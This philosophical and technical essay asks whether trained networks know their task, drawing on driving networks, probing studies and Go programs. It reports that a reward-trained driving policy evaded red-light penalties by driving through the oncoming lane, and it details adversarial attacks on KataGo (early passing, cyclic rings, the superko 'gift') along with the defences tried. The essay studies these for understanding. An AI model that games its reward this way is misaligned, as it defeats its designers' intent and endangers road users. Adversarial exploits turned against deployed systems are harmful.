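# Task representation and task awareness in trained agents

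## What it could mean for a trained system to know its task

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program does something useful. Engineers can train a network to do nothing but drive a car. It takes in camera images, puts out steering commands, and may drive well. Whether it also knows that it is driving is a separate question, and an odd one, because its training never distinguished driving from any other activity. Experiments can examine the network's internal workings, but the answer also depends on what "know" means, which experiments cannot settle.

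Two other examples are a walking robot, whose network turns joint angles and balance readings into motor commands, and a route-finding agent, which picks the next street to take on a map. Engineers can train each system separately, or they can train one network to do all three jobs, in which case it has to behave differently depending on the job. A task, in this sense, is a mapping from situations to good actions. A reward, a set of examples or an instruction can specify the mapping. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition, in which a task maps one kind of input, such as an image, to one kind of output, such as the category of the object in it.

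### Training by imitation and by reward

A policy is the function by which a trained system turns what it observes into actions. The simplest way to get one is to copy somebody. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, recorded about 72 hours of human driving with cameras behind the windscreen, and stored the driver's steering command alongside each image. Their network took in a single image and proposed a command of its own. Training then adjusted the network to shrink the average squared gap between the two:

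error = (1/N) Σ (proposed command − human command)²

where the sum runs over the N images in the training set. The numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed are the weights, of which this network had about 250,000. The activations are the changing internal values that the network computes from the weights and the current image, and they differ from one frame to the next. Pure copying lets small errors build up until the car drifts off the road, so the team added shifted and rotated images, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey the network steered for about 98 per cent of the time, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another.

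In reward training, a policy learns from scores, so it needs no driver to copy. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a formula scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving policy this way on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The same policy also controlled the other moving cars, an arrangement known as self-play. A car earned 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and small amounts for keeping near the middle of the lane. It lost points for collisions (more at higher speed), for crossing a red stop line and for accelerating too hard.

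Designers can also combine the methods. Self-play alone can produce driving conventions that work among the simulated cars but confuse people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations to a minimal reward for reaching a goal safely.

The choice of training method affects how well a policy copes with a bad position. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows two versions of a driving model starting close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, while the version trained by imitation drifts off. This is a single illustrated case, but it makes sense because self-play visits such positions often and recordings of expert drivers rarely contain them. More importantly for this section, training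 gave both versions a signal about how to act on a road but no signal that the activity was driving.

### Where the task could be

Two people who disagree about whether the driving network knows its task may mean different things by "task", such as what the designers intended or what the reward specified. Sisask and colleagues wanted their cars to stop at red lights, and their reward penalised crossing the stop line at a red light. The lines spanned only the lane that enters the intersection, and the policy learned to go round them through the oncoming lane. About 16 per cent of the 110 traffic-light violations that the team inspected were of this kind. Most of the others probably came from a difference between the training and test simulators in what counts as running a light. The reward therefore specified a slightly different task from the one the designers intended, and anyone who says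 this policy knows its task has to choose which of the two they mean.

The training data are another candidate. For the 2016 driving network, Bojarski and colleagues had labels for what the human driver was doing in each frame, such as staying in a lane, switching lanes or turning. They kept only the frames in which the driver stayed in a lane. The distinction between lane-keeping and other manoeuvres therefore determined what went into training, but the network was never given that distinction, because every frame it was trained on showed lane-keeping.

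After training, whatever the network has learned about driving is in its weights. The weights are the same on a motorway as in a forest, so only the activations, which vary with the situation, can indicate that the current task is driving. A task representation is an internal state that differs with the task and, through that difference, affects behaviour.

Designers can also supply the task from outside through a task signal, which is an input, such as a code or an instruction, that determines which of several tasks the system performs. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) adds an input for high-level commands because nobody can direct a network trained by plain imitation to take a particular turn at the next junction. The Tartu policy has a similar input. It receives most of its reward coefficients as numbers, so the same network can avoid collisions above all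 else or largely ignore them. Strictly speaking, each setting is a separate task, because changing the reward changes which actions are good. In ordinary speech they are all driving, so "trained only to drive" can describe a system trained on many tasks.

### Three senses of knowing

The least demanding sense is task competence, which means performing a task well regardless of what the system represents internally. The driving network shows this competence by keeping to its lane on roads that were not in its training data.

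Task discrimination is a stronger condition, which a system meets if it has and uses a task representation that separates one task from others. Suppose that the driving network had also learned route-finding, and that it received the same picture of a junction in both roles. It would show task discrimination if an internal state that differed between the roles caused it to steer through the junction in one and pick out the street towards the destination in the other. The lane-keeping network already makes many distinctions, such as between left and right bends, but these are all within driving.

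Task awareness means that an agent represents a task as the one it is currently doing, in a form it can use for more than performing the task, such as reporting it or noticing that it is the wrong one. If someone connected the driving network to the walking robot by mistake, and the network signalled that its current task was not driving, that would be a sign of task awareness.

A system can detect an unfamiliar input without knowing its task. Bojarski and colleagues gave their network a picture of a forest with no road in it. The activations of its first two layers, which had traced the outline of an unpaved road in another picture, were now mostly noise. The network's only output is a steering command, so it could not report a problem. An engineer could add an alarm that goes off whenever those layers turn noisy, and the alarm might well prevent accidents. But it would not go off if the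 car was on an ordinary road when it was supposed to be parking, because the picture would be familiar even though the task was wrong.

There are three views of what a system needs in order to know its task. The competence view is that task competence is sufficient, because having learned to perform a task is already a way of knowing it. The contrast view is that task discrimination is necessary and sufficient, because knowing one's task means being able to tell it from other tasks. The self-representation view is that only task awareness is sufficient. The lane-keeping network clearly qualifies on the competence view, but nothing in its training gives much reason to expect that it would qualify on either of the others.

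### Measuring what activity reveals about the task

Information theory offers a way to put a number on how well a network's activity separates tasks. Its basic quantity is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something before anyone finds out. If T is the task and p(t) is the probability of each possible task t, the entropy of T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, once an observer learns something else, here the activations A:

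I(T; A) = H(T) − H(T | A)

The last term is the uncertainty about the task that remains when the activations are known.

If a network drives, walks and finds routes, each a third of the time, the entropy of the task is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If the network's activity has a different pattern for each task, an observer can identify the task from the activity, which therefore carries all 1.585 bits. If the activity only separates driving from the other two tasks, the observer has no uncertainty when the task is driving, but one bit otherwise, because walking and route-finding are still equally likely. The average remaining uncertainty is ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1, or about 0.667 bits, so the mutual information between the activity and the task is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. An observer guessing the task from this activity would be right two thirds of the time, compared with one third for blind guessing.

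*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) divides mutual information by the entropy of the task, which gives a score between 0 and 1. In the example the score would be about 0.58. The network identifies driving perfectly, but its activity doesn't distinguish walking from route-finding, which is the only reason the score is below 1. Both mutual information and the score depend on the set of tasks and how often each comes up, as well as on the network. If driving is the only task, the entropy is zero and the activity can't carry any information about the task. The contrast view's main argument starts from this case.

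### Present in the activations, or in use

Researchers can't calculate the mutual information directly for a large network, so they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a given property from the network's activations. To look for the task in the three-job network, they would keep its weights fixed, run it on all three jobs, and label the recorded activations by job. They would then train a classifier on some of these activations and test it on the rest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property.

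He also explains that the method's main weakness is that the probe and the network are separate systems, trained in separate steps, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Later work treats this point as settled. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it is causally used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never use.

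One experiment comes very close to the case of a network trained for a single task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks they used only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe identified the tense of new sentences from the simplest of these networks with 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.4 per cent for a network trained on equally many examples in which tense varied. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Much of the probe's accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 61 per cent, still above chance and again almost the same with and without variation in tense.

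These networks are tiny by current standards, but in a network of any size, a property that never varied during training can still be readable afterwards. If someone fed the driving-only network pictures from a car and pictures from a walking robot, a probe would quite likely tell them apart because the pictures differ. That would be poor evidence that the network represents driving as a task.

Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to alter or remove the property in the activations and compare the network's predictions with the original ones. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain a particularly clear version with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose that a certain group of activations is thought to hold the sum of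 the first two. An experimenter can run the network on 4, 5 and 6, then copy that group of activations into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output of the second run should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the activations hold the sum and the network uses it.

For a trained agent, the closest study to the route-finding example uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets around a small grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on an agent that had learned the game by reward, and the probes could predict which squares the agent would later step onto and from which direction. The team then built levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's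 vector for "never stepped on" to the activations for squares on the short path, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they added random vectors of similar size. A matching intervention on the routes of boxes worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, also well above its random baseline. The agent was evidently using the information the probes had found, but that information was a plan within one task. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent represents the task of playing Sokoban at all.

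Nam and colleagues studied task representations directly. Their network answers questions about animals, and a task signal selects which class of features a question is about. They switched off different combinations of units in the layer that represents the task and found that many strongly active units mattered little for correct answers.

Interventions can also mislead. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a powerful intervention may damage other information in the activations, so that behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the property being tested. Copying in activations from another real run, as in the adding example, lowers this risk somewhat. Predicting a specific result lowers it further, because damage might well change the adding network's output but would be unlikely to produce exactly 12 every time. The equivalent test for the three-job network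 would be to copy activations from a route-finding run into a driving run and see whether the network starts to pick streets. This test isn't possible with the network trained only to drive, because there is no run of another task to copy from.

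## The view that knowing a task requires alternatives to it

The game designer Frank Lantz argued for the contrast view in his 2024 essay *How to Play a Game*. He imagines a card printed with the best move for every situation in blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but nobody would say that the card is playing. The card does make distinctions of a kind, since its instruction can change when the dealer shows a 7 instead of a 6. But it can't distinguish blackjack from gin rummy, because everything on it is about blackjack. Lantz concludes that the card is a strategy, which players can follow or drop, and that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is one too.

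The example is persuasive partly because Lantz sets opposite cases beside it. A small child who barely understands the rules plays badly, but is clearly playing. Lantz also suggests that a casino plays blackjack although its dealers don't. A dealer has to stand on 17, whereas the casino chooses whether to offer the game, notices how it is going and can change the stakes. Skill is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for playing, which counts against the view that knowing a task is only a matter of skill.

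Lantz writes about "seeing" a game. In terms of knowing a task, his argument runs as follows:

1. To know what one is doing, one must be able to pick it out from other things.
2. A strategy for a single game responds only to differences within that game.
3. So a strategy for a single game cannot pick that game out from others.
4. AlphaGo and similar programs are strategies for a single game, though very complex ones.
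5. So these programs do not know that they are playing Go.

The same reasoning would apply to a network trained only to drive. Most of the disagreement is about premise 1, a general claim about knowledge, and premise 4, a factual claim about particular programs.

Lantz allows that a card might be able to tell games apart, but adds, "You'd need a very large card." Such a card could open with a line that sends the reader to one page for blackjack and another for gin rummy. It would distinguish the games in the same loose sense that the small card distinguishes a 6 from a 7, but most people would still deny that it plays either game. This counts against the contrast view's claim that task discrimination is sufficient for knowing a task, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

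### The zero-information argument

Information theory gives premise 1 a mathematical counterpart. If a network only ever drives, the probability that the task is driving is 1, and the entropy of the task is

H(T) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0

Uncertainty about the task is already zero, so learning the activations can't reduce it, and the mutual information between the activations and the task is also zero. This holds for every network, however large or skilled. Many accounts of representation assume that a state must carry information about something to represent it. If they are right, no activation represents the task during training.

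The proof is sound, but its result depends on the range of situations as well as on the network. Suppose an engineer shows the finished network pictures from a car 90 per cent of the time and pictures from a walking robot 10 per cent of the time. The entropy of the task is now about 0.47 bits. If the activations differ reliably between the two kinds of picture, they carry all 0.47 bits, even though the engineer has not changed any weights. The earlier figure was zero because the task never varied, and it doesn't show that the network lacks a state that would separate driving from walking if both came up. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could read verb tense almost as well from networks that had never seen it vary, which is a reason not to assume that such a state is missing.

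Something that never varies can also shape a system thoroughly. The activations of a walking robot trained under constant gravity carry no information about the strength of gravity, but the robot would probably stumble on the Moon because its learned weights suit conditions on Earth. The competence view addresses whether information held in weights amounts to knowledge.

A more modest version of the argument is harder to reject. Training scores the network only on what it does in driving situations. Two networks that act identically in those situations get the same score, even if only one has an internal state that would distinguish driving from walking. Training therefore doesn't favor having such a state, and if one develops, it is a by-product of something else, such as roads and forest floors looking different.

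### Evans and Schaffer

Two philosophers offer support for premise 1. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every other property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for any other thing b they can think about. He called this the generality constraint. It rests on the idea that thoughts have parts, and that someone who has grasped a part can use it in new combinations. If a system could think "this is driving" but not "this is walking" or "that other car is driving", Evans's argument would give us reason to doubt that it was thinking about driving at all.

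The constraint doesn't quite establish the contrast view, because it covers only properties of which the thinker already has a conception. A system with no idea of any activity except driving would trivially satisfy the half about properties. A contrast theorist has to add that an idea with no possible substitutes isn't a separate part of a thought. This goes beyond Evans's reasoning, though it seems a natural extension of it. Evans also intended the constraint for conceptual thought and allowed for states that carry information in other ways, which probably describes a steering network better.

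Jonathan Schaffer's *Contrastive Knowledge* (2005) comes closer to supporting the view. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a relation between a person and a fact. Schaffer adds a third element, an alternative, so that people always know one thing rather than another. I can know I have hands rather than stumps, because I can rule out stumps by looking. It doesn't follow that I know I have hands rather than being a brain in a vat with the illusion of hands. On this account, the question "Does the network know that it is driving?" is incomplete. A network that had learned both driving and parking might know it was driving rather than parking, without knowing it was on a real road rather than in a simulator.

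For Schaffer, though, the relevant alternative comes from the question someone is asking, and the knower need not have encountered it. A birdwatcher who has never seen an ostrich can know that the bird on the feeder is a robin rather than an ostrich. Schaffer's theory therefore supports the claim that knowledge involves contrasts, but not that a learner must have met those contrasts in training.

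### Gellner's objection

The philosopher Ernest Gellner attacked a similar idea in *Words and Things* (1959), his polemic against the Oxford philosophy of ordinary language. What he called the contrast theory of meaning holds that a term is meaningful only if there is, or could be, something it doesn't apply to. Philosophers could use the theory to dismiss any sweeping claim, such as that everything is material, on the grounds that a word that applies to everything is uninformative. Gellner thought this much too hasty, partly because the theory is itself a sweeping claim. It attributes a contrast to every meaningful term, so it has trouble meeting its own requirement. More generally, a claim with no exceptions can still be informative, and it would be strange if being true of everything made it meaningless.

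Lantz raises a version of the same worry in a footnote, asking whether being completely embedded in the universe means that people can't see it.

Contrast theorists can reply that a possible contrast is enough, so "Everything is material" is meaningful because something immaterial could have existed, even if nothing immaterial does. This is a good defence of the theory of meaning, but it creates a problem for Lantz. Driving has plenty of possible and actual contrasts, so a network trained only to drive passes this test, and so does the blackjack card. To exclude them, a contrast theorist has to require that the system itself can draw the contrasts. That requirement concerns abilities, so Gellner's objection to a theory of word meaning doesn't obviously affect it.

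### The attacks on KataGo

Besides the card, Lantz cites a trick that lets a mediocre amateur like himself beat KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. He thinks the trick works because Go programs are stuck inside the game and have no concept of winning or losing.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

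In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The team could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions that searched more.

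Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The team then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Training a new adversary against the protected version produced the cyclic attack, which the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes. The adversary builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to save it despite many chances.

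The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly in a game the team published under the title *Human games*. But a Go expert on the team learned its attack from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from cyclic positions. This protected KataGo against the original adversary but not against adversaries that trained further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual convolutional network with a vision transformer.

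| Version attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | original cyclic | 32 | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
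| December 2023, more such training | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, more again | new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | final cyclic from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network becomes superhuman at about 64 visits, so these attacks mostly beat very strong opponents. The transformer was weaker and needed tens of thousands of visits to reach the level of top humans. The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks, and more search also helps. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536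 visits.

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest with a published test of this kind, so it is unclear how well current versions resist. A July 2026 match tested KataGo's ordinary strength instead. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) attributes his win in the deciding game to calm territorial play. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

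### Ignorance of the game, or of some positions

Lantz reads the attacks as evidence that KataGo can't see the game. The details mostly favour the narrower explanation that KataGo misjudges a certain class of positions.

Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning in games it lost. The estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. KataGo therefore detects that it is losing, but far too late. The team also compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed or broke the ring. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and training on cyclic positions altered the same channels in a similar way. A general inability to represent Go as a game would be unlikely to depend on a single stone or to improve with more training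 on Go.

KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned to judge a group's safety by passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. In a large ring, the counts could go round and include the same points repeatedly. Large rings are very rare in self-play, so training would seldom correct the mistake. The transformer's defeat shows that the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself. This gives contrast theorists some support, because a lack of variety in training probably did cause the blindness. But the missing variety was within Go, and nothing suggests that training on gin rummy would have supplied it. Neither team ran the direct test, which would be to attack both a network trained only on Go and an equally good Go player trained on several games.

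Lantz also observes, correctly, that KataGo loses to the same trick over and over. But its weights are fixed during play and it has no memory of earlier games. A person who forgot each game after it ended might also fall for the trick repeatedly, and would still know that the game was Go. Lantz says that KataGo does not notice, care or decide to do something different, and that its developers do this for it when they patch it. The nine rounds of attack and defence automated part of that process, since each defeat led to further training, but a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. Caring about a result is also a different requirement from being able to tell one game from another.

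Premise 4 also needs correcting, because KataGo trained on more than one set of rules. Its training varied the scoring method, the rules on repetition and self-capture, and the points given to White for moving second, and the network received these settings as inputs. Like the reward coefficients of the Tartu driving policy, these inputs are a task signal, and each combination of settings is, strictly speaking, a separate task. KataGo therefore trained on many alternative tasks, although all were forms of Go.

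One of the newer attacks suggests that this wasn't enough. In the "gift" attack, which won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. A "superko" rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents the recapture. KataGo's inputs mark the moves that this rule forbids, but its developer found that its predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko setting changes. This failure is closer to not knowing which game it is playing than the one the cyclic attack exposed. But Tseng and colleagues note that the gift wouldn't benefit KataGo under the other rule either, so confusing the two rules can't fully explain the mistake.

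### Three strengths of the requirement

The claim that knowing a task requires alternatives could mean that the system must have encountered alternatives in training, that it must be able to represent them, or only that they must exist.

Requiring only that alternatives exist is too weak for Lantz's purpose, since the blackjack card meets that requirement just because gin rummy exists. Meeting it shows only that there is a distinct task to know about, and nothing about the system.

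The zero-information argument appears to support the requirement that the system must have met alternatives, but this requirement looks too strong. Two networks could have exactly the same weights even though one was trained on driving alone and the other on driving and walking. They would have the same activations and take the same actions in every situation, yet under this requirement only the second could know its task. Some philosophers think that what a state represents depends on its history, and they could accept this. For anyone interested in what a system can do, it is hard to see what the difference in history adds. Meeting alternatives also does not guarantee that a system will distinguish them, as the gift attack illustrates.

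The remaining demand is that the system be able to represent alternatives, which best fits Evans's constraint and Lantz's claim that the card could never tell the games apart. "Able" has to mean able with its present weights, because further training could teach almost any large network about walking. This reading settles some cases for the lane-keeping network. The network computes its activations from a single image, so its internal states cannot differ between driving down a street and parking there if the camera image is the same. It could separate driving only from activities that look different through the camera, such as walking through a forest.

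## The view that mastering a task is already knowing it

People often judge what someone knows by what they can do. A cyclist who rides safely through traffic knows how to cycle, even if she can't explain how she balances and has never compared cycling with anything else. The competence view judges trained systems the same way. It holds that a network that drives well knows how to drive, and that there is no further fact about whether it knows its task.

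This view rests on a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. When people call someone shrewd or silly, he argued, they attribute an ability or inability, not knowledge or ignorance of particular truths. He rejected the assumption that intelligent action always begins with consulting a truth about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, his most famous objection is that this assumption leads to a regress. People can consult a truth intelligently or stupidly, so consulting it intelligently would require first consulting another truth, and so on forever. To avoid the regress, an agent must at some point act intelligently without first consulting a truth.

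If mastering a task is already knowing it, a driving network doesn't need an internal statement that its task is driving. The statement would be useless unless the network could also apply it well, which would be another case of knowing how to do something.

Ryle did not think, however, that performing well was enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a trained circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls them intelligent. An intelligent agent applies standards as well as meeting them, which involves noticing mistakes, correcting them and learning from examples. The lane-keeping network of Bojarski and colleagues does a little of this, since it steers back when the car drifts. But its weights are fixed after training, so it can't learn from a bad drive. The algorithm that trained it did correct mistakes, by adjusting the weights. Ryle's condition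 therefore fits the network and its training algorithm together better than the finished network alone.

Julia Tanney's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the competence view some support. Her puppy, Rasteau, learned within a few days to sit on command. We can say equally naturally that he knows how to sit when told to and that he knows that he should sit. Tanney thinks these mean the same thing, and nobody supposes that the puppy has grasped a proposition. By the same standard, a network that knows how to keep to its lane might also know that it should. A contrast theorist could reply that Rasteau has alternatives, since he also learned to stay, and that we say he knows he should sit partly because he sits on one command and stays on the other.

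### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, rejected a fundamental distinction between knowing how and knowing that. On their analysis, someone knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way she could swim. This condition seems too easy to meet, because a beginner who watches a swimmer and correctly believes her instructor's remark, "That is a way you could swim too", would still sink if she tried.

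Stanley and Williamson answer that she must also think of the method under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means grasping it in a form that can guide her own movements. Some critics find this notion obscure, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it doesn't solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the system can carry out.

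On this analysis, if the network knows how to drive, it knows a truth about driving, and so seems to know something about its task. That supports the competence view, but the analysis also makes it harder to establish that the network knows how to drive. To know a truth about driving, a system presumably needs some idea of driving, and Evans's generality constraint then applies to that idea. The network's weights resemble a program in that they break the step from image to steering command into many small calculations, but none of those calculations has to represent driving as a whole. The competence view is therefore easier to defend on Ryle's account, which doesn't require an idea of driving.

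Philosophers on both sides agree that ability alone isn't enough for knowing how. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she unconsciously taps her cigarette packet whenever she smokes. Susie reliably annoys Joe, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. The usual explanation is that she can't do it intentionally.

This is awkward for the competence view, because it is far from clear that a driving network does anything intentionally. But Susie's method works by luck, since the smoking she relies on has no effect. The driving network's success is not lucky in this way, because training selected its responses for being those a good driver would make. A competence theorist could argue that this training history plays the same role for the network that an intention plays for a person.

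### How learning can give a system a task

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) contains a detailed theory of this kind. To explain why an internal state of a brain or machine represents one thing and not another, Shea begins with what the system achieves. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and relevant external conditions. Second, the system must tend to produce it because of evolution, learning, the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, or a designer's intention.

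Task functions help to fix what internal states represent. An internal state may stand in a useful relation to something outside the system, for example by varying reliably with it. If that relation explains how the system performs its task function, the state represents the thing in question. For the lane-keeping network, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The outcome is that the car stays in its lane. The steering commands are the means.
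2. The network produces this outcome robustly, from many different images, on different roads, and from positions slightly off course.
3. Engineers designed the network for this purpose, and training found weights that achieve it. Staying in lane is therefore a task function.
4. Some activations in the first two layers vary with the outline of the road. If this helps to explain how the car stays in its lane, they represent the outline of the road.
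5. If a long shadow produces the same activations and the car swerves, the activations misrepresent the road, which explains the failure.

The third step depends more on the designers than it seems to. Shea counts an outcome as stabilised by learning when producing it contributes, through learning, to the system's tendency to produce it. The Tartu policy fits this well, because the results of its own driving in the simulator changed its weights. The imitation network never controlled a car during training, so keeping a car in its lane had no direct effect on its weights. It learned to match the commands of people who were keeping their own cars in lane. The case for attributing the larger function to it therefore rests mainly on what the engineers intended.

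In either case, Shea's theory helps the competence view by giving a principled sense in which driving is the network's own task, one at which it can succeed or fail. It also explains why the activations are about roads and not merely patterns of pixels, without requiring the network to have been exposed to any other activity.

On Shea's theory, the lane-keeping network would represent driving only if it had a state whose relation to that task helped explain its success. The network succeeds by responding to the road, and a state marking the activity as driving would add nothing, because the right command doesn't depend on it. So on this theory, a system can have a task, and internal states whose meaning depends on that task, without representing what the task is. A competence theorist can accept this and say that knowing a task doesn't require representing it.

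Shea also accepts that if a chance event assembled an exact copy of a person, the copy's internal states would at first have no task functions, because it would have no history. Many people find this hard to believe. The states of a network whose weights came together by accident would also lack task functions at first, even if it drove perfectly. So on Shea's version of the competence view, present competence isn't sufficient.

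### Lyre on Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Holger Lyre also gives learning a central role, and he applies the idea to Go, which Lantz also discusses. Lyre's *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine behaves intelligently but isn't intelligent, because it only retrieves sentences that somebody else prepared. Lantz's blackjack card is essentially a small version of this machine.

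Lyre thinks Block's objection applies directly to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, judged them using knowledge its programmers had taken from grandmasters, and couldn't learn. Lyre concludes that Deep Blue didn't really play chess. He finds the objection much less plausible for AlphaGo, which learned from a database of human moves and then by playing against itself, because its programmers supplied far less of its skill and knew its internal workings only in outline.

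The contrast is weaker than he suggests. Deep Blue did draw on a database of grandmaster games, but it mainly worked out the consequences of moves as positions arose. AlphaGo also searched ahead. The main difference is that AlphaGo learned how to judge positions, while Deep Blue's judgments were programmed, and it isn't obvious why only learned judgments should count towards playing a game. On Shea's definition, a system can get a task function from design as well as from learning, so winning at chess would be a task function of Deep Blue.

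Lyre's more helpful account of meaning distinguishes functional role from external reference. A knight in chess has its meaning because it looks different from the other pieces and has a particular role under the rules. A word such as "tree" also refers to something outside language, and grammar doesn't determine what that is. Go stones don't refer to anything, so a system that has learned their roles has everything essential to their meaning within the game. In Breakout, by contrast, the Atari game in which a ball knocks stones out of a wall, a network may learn stable patterns that play the roles of ball and racket, but unlike a human player, it has never had contact with a real ball or racket.

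Even so, Lyre ends up close to Lantz, for a different reason. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a god creating a two-minute copy of part of England, in which someone writes down what a mathematician would write when calculating. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to mean that this person isn't calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics to take part in. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it takes no part in the shared, public practice that gives the rules their authority. This verdict depends on Wittgenstein's ideas, which Lyre describes as radical and controversial. But Lyre also concludes, without relying on those ideas, that AlphaGo and its successors have no connection to the world beyond the roles they learned inside their games.

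That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what he says about translation programs. He allows them an indirect connection to social practice because they learned from texts by human speakers. AlphaGo first learned from the games of human Go players, so it should have some indirect connection too. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, would be a better example of a system with none.

The lane-keeping network does better than AlphaGo on Lyre's distinctions. It receives light from real roads and moves a real car, so its states are connected to the world in a way that AlphaGo's are not. It also learned from people who were taking part in the practice of driving. But these points concern what its states are about and where its skill came from. The skill could be fully connected to roads and drivers even if the network had no means of telling driving from something else.

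### Information in the weights

The zero-information argument concerns activations. A competence theorist can reply that activations are the wrong place to look for the task, because a network trained for one task stores what it has learned in its weights.

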